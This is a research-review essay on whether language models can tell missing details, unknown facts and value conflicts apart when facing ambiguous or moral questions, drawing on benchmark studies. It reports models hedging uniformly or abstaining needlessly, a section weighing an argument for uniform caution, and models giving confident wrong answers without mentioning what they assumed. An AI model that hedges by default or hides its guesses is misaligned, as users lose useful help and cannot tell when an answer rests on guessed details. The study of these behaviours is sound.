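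On questions that require knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72 out of 100 at recognising flawed questions and 29 at recognising its own limits. A model that attributed every difficulty to the question would score 67 on the first measure, only slightly below Gemini's 72. Choosing between the two labels at random would give an average of 50 across the two scores. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 50.5, GPT-5 mini 59.3 and the older GPT-4o 72.4, so newer models are not necessarily better at this.

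Reasoning at length sometimes made attribution worse. On mathematical questions, the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B scored 84.8 at recognising its own limits and the reasoning version scored 0, although their accuracy was almost the same. Ren and colleagues suggest that reasoning training gives a model a strong expectation that a solution exists, so it attributes its failures to the question.

Even a perfect score on this benchmark would not show whether a model can tell the sources of ambiguity apart in moral questions. The "data uncertainty" label covers both incomplete maths problems and questions such as what people who were born deaf hear when they think, so a model could label both correctly without being able to distinguish a missing detail from a question that has no single answer.

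### Finding the source through a follow-up question

Liu and colleagues noticed that models that were poor at naming the source could still write sensible follow-up questions. Their remedy therefore works backwards from the follow-up question:

1. The model writes a question about whatever is confusing it.
2. If the question only repeats the original one, the likely problem is limited ability, and the model should reason step by step.
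3. If the question has one factual answer, the model should search for it.
4. If several answers would fit, the model should ask the user.

When it is unclear whether a question has several fitting answers, the model is given a made-up answer and asked for a different one. If it is told that the answer to "Which city are you referring to?" is New York, it can easily suggest London, so the user has to choose. When the question is about an obscure fact, the model tends to repeat the answer it was given because it knows no other.

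The table shows how often models identified the source of ambiguity directly, from the follow-up question alone, and from the follow-up question and the made-up answer together.

| Model | Directly | From the follow-up question | With the made-up answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 56.9% | 60.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55.2% | 57.7% | 60.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 40.8% | 53.7% | 54.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 45.4% | 52.9% | 54.8% |

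Most of the improvement comes from writing the follow-up question first. Even the best models still get about two in five cases wrong with this method.

Better follow-up questions should help further, so Liu and colleagues developed a training method called InteractDPO. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs to make the preferred one more likely. Ordinary DPO uses pairs prepared before training, whereas InteractDPO has the model write new questions during training and send them to a search system or a simulated user. A question is preferred if the reply leads to a correct answer and rejected if it doesn't.

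They trained Qwen2.5-7B this way and had GPT-4o judge the source of ambiguity from the questions Qwen asked. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 60.6%, the same as when GPT-4o wrote the questions itself. Ordinary DPO reached 58.5%. The difference between the two training methods is about 14 of the 650 cases, which is weak evidence that the interaction matters, but training in general clearly helped.

The remedy would probably fail on the car-keys question. "Does he get lost on the way home?" could be answered yes or no, so the method would correctly send it to the daughter. "How likely is he to crash this year?" has one true answer in principle, but a model told "1%" could just as easily suggest "3%", so the method would send her that question too, and she would guess. "How much does his independence matter compared with a stranger's safety?" also has several possible answers. The method would treat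 all three questions as ambiguous because it checks only whether other answers are possible. It would also need to check whether the daughter already knows the answer, would have to find something out, or would have to make up her mind.

Ren and colleagues trained models directly to attribute their uncertainty to its source. They rewrote maths problems to be incomplete or far too hard, then gave the model a reward of 1 for a correct answer or label, 0 for wrongly saying the problem was beyond it, and −1 for anything else. Although the training used only maths, Qwen3-8B's average attribution score rose from 48.2 to 62.7 on knowledge questions and from 33.0 to 63.5 on reasoning questions, with no loss of accuracy. This is encouraging, but moral questions would need different labels and people to assign them. The reward also makes "this is beyond me" the safe choice whenever the model is unsure.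 If "reasonable people disagree" were the safe choice in a moral version, the training could easily teach models to hedge uniformly.

### What models do when they reply freely

Although models in ConfuseBench often treated questions as ambiguous, models usually answer ambiguous questions without asking for clarification. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can recognise ambiguous questions but typically answer more than 95% of the time, and that 80–95% of responses contain an answer with neither a refusal nor a clarifying question. Similarly, the models that Kilov and colleagues tested could name missing details when a prompt told them to look. ConfuseBench offered three ways of dealing with uncertainty and no option to answer straight away, which probably explains much of the difference.

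The study closest to the decisive test uses matched factual questions. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, on two versions of 142 questions. The second version of each question omitted the person or thing it was about. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

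The models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. Their error rate on the questions they answered was 52.0%, compared with 39.1% for the complete versions. But wrong answers contained a hedge only 27.3% of the time when the question was incomplete, compared with 22.3% when it was complete, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing context or stated what the model had assumed.

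Figures from Sadi and colleagues imply that models hedged somewhat more often when a detail was missing, in about 22% of all answers to incomplete questions compared with 14% of answers to complete ones. Their conclusion that the wording of a guess doesn't reveal that it is a guess is therefore slightly too strong. But the hedges seldom identified the missing detail. A user who reads "I think it was the Apache" can tell that the model is unsure, but not that they forgot to name the chief.

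The study also shows how easily coding can go wrong. Both raters had marked many requests for clarification as incorrect answers, with almost perfect agreement, and a later review reclassified 247 replies. In a moral version of the test, raters could just as consistently put "Does he get lost?" and "It depends on your values" in the same category. The study included 100 opinion questions in matched versions, but its main measure for them was whether the reply was one-sided, which can't distinguish a question about a detail from a list of perspectives.

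Models differ greatly in how they reply to everyday moral problems. In *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (2026), GPT-4.1 Mini and two Llama models more often discussed the situation without an explicit moral judgement, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an explicit opinion about 65% of the time. The models were given the same problems, so what looks like a response to a hard case is at least partly a tendency of the particular model. The study didn't vary why the cases were hard, so it can't show whether any model responds differently to different sources of ambiguity.

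### Why abstention scores can't reveal the confusion

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. The benchmark includes moral dilemmas from the MoralChoice survey and counts a firm choice in the "high-ambiguity" ones as a failure.

On average across the datasets, Qwen2.5-32B held back on 71% of the questions where it should have, GPT-4o on 69% and the reasoning model o1 on 66%. For the small Llama 3.1 8B, the rates by category were:

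| Why the question has no definite answer | Held back |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | 79% |
| The context lacks a detail | 69% |
| It is unclear what the user means | 82% |
| The answer depends on personal views | 73% |

These categories are fairly close to the three sources of moral ambiguity, but the scores don't show what kind of reply the model gave. A second model judged the replies. When a question lacked details, it was told to accept either a clarifying question or "a well-rounded statement that includes multiple perspectives". It was told to accept the same kind of statement for subjective questions. A chatbot that answered everything with a balanced paragraph could therefore do very well in both categories. If the daughter left out that her father gets lost, a chatbot would get the same credit for asking about it as for listing the arguments for autonomy.

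The moral dilemmas make this worse, because MoralChoice's "high-ambiguity" label mixes the sources of ambiguity. In the scenario where a sister refuses her medicine, a model that asks her age and a model that discusses liberty and welfare would both count as holding back. The judge's input also included the label for whether the model was supposed to hold back. This may have influenced its judgments, although they matched people's on 88% of a sample.

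The benchmark is still useful for finding models that hold back too rarely. But training a model to score higher on it could make uniform hedging more common, as with Tsvilodub and colleagues' tests.

### Indecision about who gets a kidney

Models are seldom undecided when a moral choice comes with fixed options. *Who Gets the Kidney?* gave people and models pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents, with the option of flipping a coin. People chose the coin in a noticeable share of cases, spread fairly evenly across the scenarios, while models almost never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the other models, but still far less often than people. This fits with CLASH, where GPT-5 usually took a side on behalf of characters who were torn.

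The even spread among people is surprising, because some of the choices were much harder than others. One explanation is that some respondents chose the coin on principle. Someone who thinks nobody should rank lives will flip a coin whoever the patients are. This uniform indecision isn't confusion, because the same reason applies to every case.

People can also be undecided for reasons that depend on the case. Both patients may seem to deserve the kidney, neither may, or the two may be too similar to choose between. The study adapted these reasons from McElfresh and colleagues (2021), who modelled people's indecision in the same kind of choice, and tried each as the wording of the undecided option. It also tried "I need more information". Models rarely chose any of these options, though the wording affected Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

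This experiment comes close to testing whether models distinguish missing details from conflicting values, but it offered the reasons separately. Offering them side by side would show which one a model selects. The scenarios would also need changing, because they describe each of the two patients with only three facts and are plainly missing details. "I need more information" would be a sensible answer to nearly every scenario, and a doctor would want to know how well each patient would do with the kidney.

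The study then fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 choices made by 132 people. None of the models had chosen the coin before this training, and afterwards they chose it fairly often. But more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a decision, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person chose the coin. The study concludes that the models learned to be undecided without learning when. That conclusion may be too harsh, because if choosing the coin depends more on the person than on the patients, a model that sees only the patients can't predict who will choose it. Still, the result shows that training a model on indecision doesn't guarantee that it will be undecided in the right cases.

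### Why might models respond alike?

One possible cause is that training data contain few examples of asking for a missing detail. Kirichenko and colleagues studied Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a version after each stage of training. A small Tülu model got worse at holding back when a question lacked context during the stage that trained it to imitate example answers. They suspect that the examples included few questions of this kind.

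Preference training is another possible cause. In the next stage, Tülu learned from comparisons between answers, and its average rate of holding back rose by ten percentage points in both the small and large versions. So this kind of training can make a model more cautious in general, but it is unclear whether it favours one kind of caution over another. A rater who reads the daughter's message doesn't know her father, so a balanced paragraph may look more complete than "Does he get lost?" The benefit of the question appears only in the next reply. Researchers could test this by having some raters compare single replies and others compare whole conversations.

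The evidence about rewards for correct answers is stronger, but it mostly explains why models hedge too little. When Ren and colleagues trained a model only on maths problems that had answers, its score at recognising flawed reasoning questions fell from 68.6 to 21.4. Including incomplete and very hard problems in the training kept the score at 68.5. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models abstained 24% less than the models they were built from, and often answered after expressing uncertainty in their reasoning. The size of the effect varies, since Tülu's reward training lowered its average score by only a point or two.

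How often a model hedges depends at least as much on the format of the prompt as on any lasting tendency, so a claim that a model "hedges on moral questions" means little unless it specifies the prompt. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that how often the same four models withheld a verdict on Reddit posts depended heavily on the instructions. In the kidney experiment, Gemini 1.5 Pro hardly ever chose the coin in a continuous conversation. When it saw each pair of patients separately, it always chose the coin in two scenarios where the patients differed only in how much they drank.

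Developers' written rules could also produce uniform hedging. A rule that calls for balance on contested topics suits public controversies, but a model may apply it to anything that sounds moral, including a question with a missing detail. Such a rule can also be hard to apply. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which two opposite answers both failed OpenAI's requirement for an objective point of view. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a more specific system prompt that told models to answer "I don't know" when evidence was insufficient, to ask for clarification when a question was underspecified, and to give broad views instead of personal opinions. The prompt made models hold back more often without making them much more likely to do so needlessly. The scoring treated all these replies alike, so the result doesn't show whether the models followed each instruction in the right cases.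 Coding the same replies by kind would show this with little extra work.

### The case for uniform caution

Some people might defend uniform hedging as the safest policy for a system that often misidentifies the source of ambiguity, since a general hedge is rarely disastrous. It also discourages users from treating a chatbot as an authority, and it suits the many real questions that involve several sources at once.

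A simple calculation shows when this argument works. Let *a* be the chance that the model identifies the source correctly. Suppose a reply that fits the source is worth 1, a general hedge is worth *h*, and a specific reply aimed at the wrong source is worth *w*. The specific reply is better on average when

*a* + (1 − *a*)*w* > *h*.

If *a* is 0.6, about the best result on ConfuseBench, and a hedge is worth 0.4, the specific reply is better when a mistaken one is useless but harmless (*w* = 0), because its average value is 0.6. If a mistaken reply does as much harm as a fitting one does good (*w* = −1), that average falls to 0.2 and the hedge is better.

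So the argument for caution is a strong reason not to give a verdict based on guessed details, which could leave a dangerous driver on the road, but a much weaker reason not to ask a question. If the chatbot asks whether the father gets lost and he doesn't, the daughter has lost a few seconds. Recommending an unnecessary driving assessment would be a bigger inconvenience, but still far less harmful than a crash.

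A hedge is useful as a warning only if the model doesn't hedge every answer. In Sadi and colleagues' experiment, answers with a hedge were wrong 64% of the time and answers without one 40% of the time, so a user could learn a little from whether an answer was hedged.

A chatbot that can't identify the source of the ambiguity can still be cautious and specific. It could combine the conditional answers described earlier into one reply to the daughter, covering the missing details first, then the unknown risk and then her values. This reply takes longer to read than a hedge alone, and a worried user may find it too much, but the daughter can stop at the part that applies to her father.
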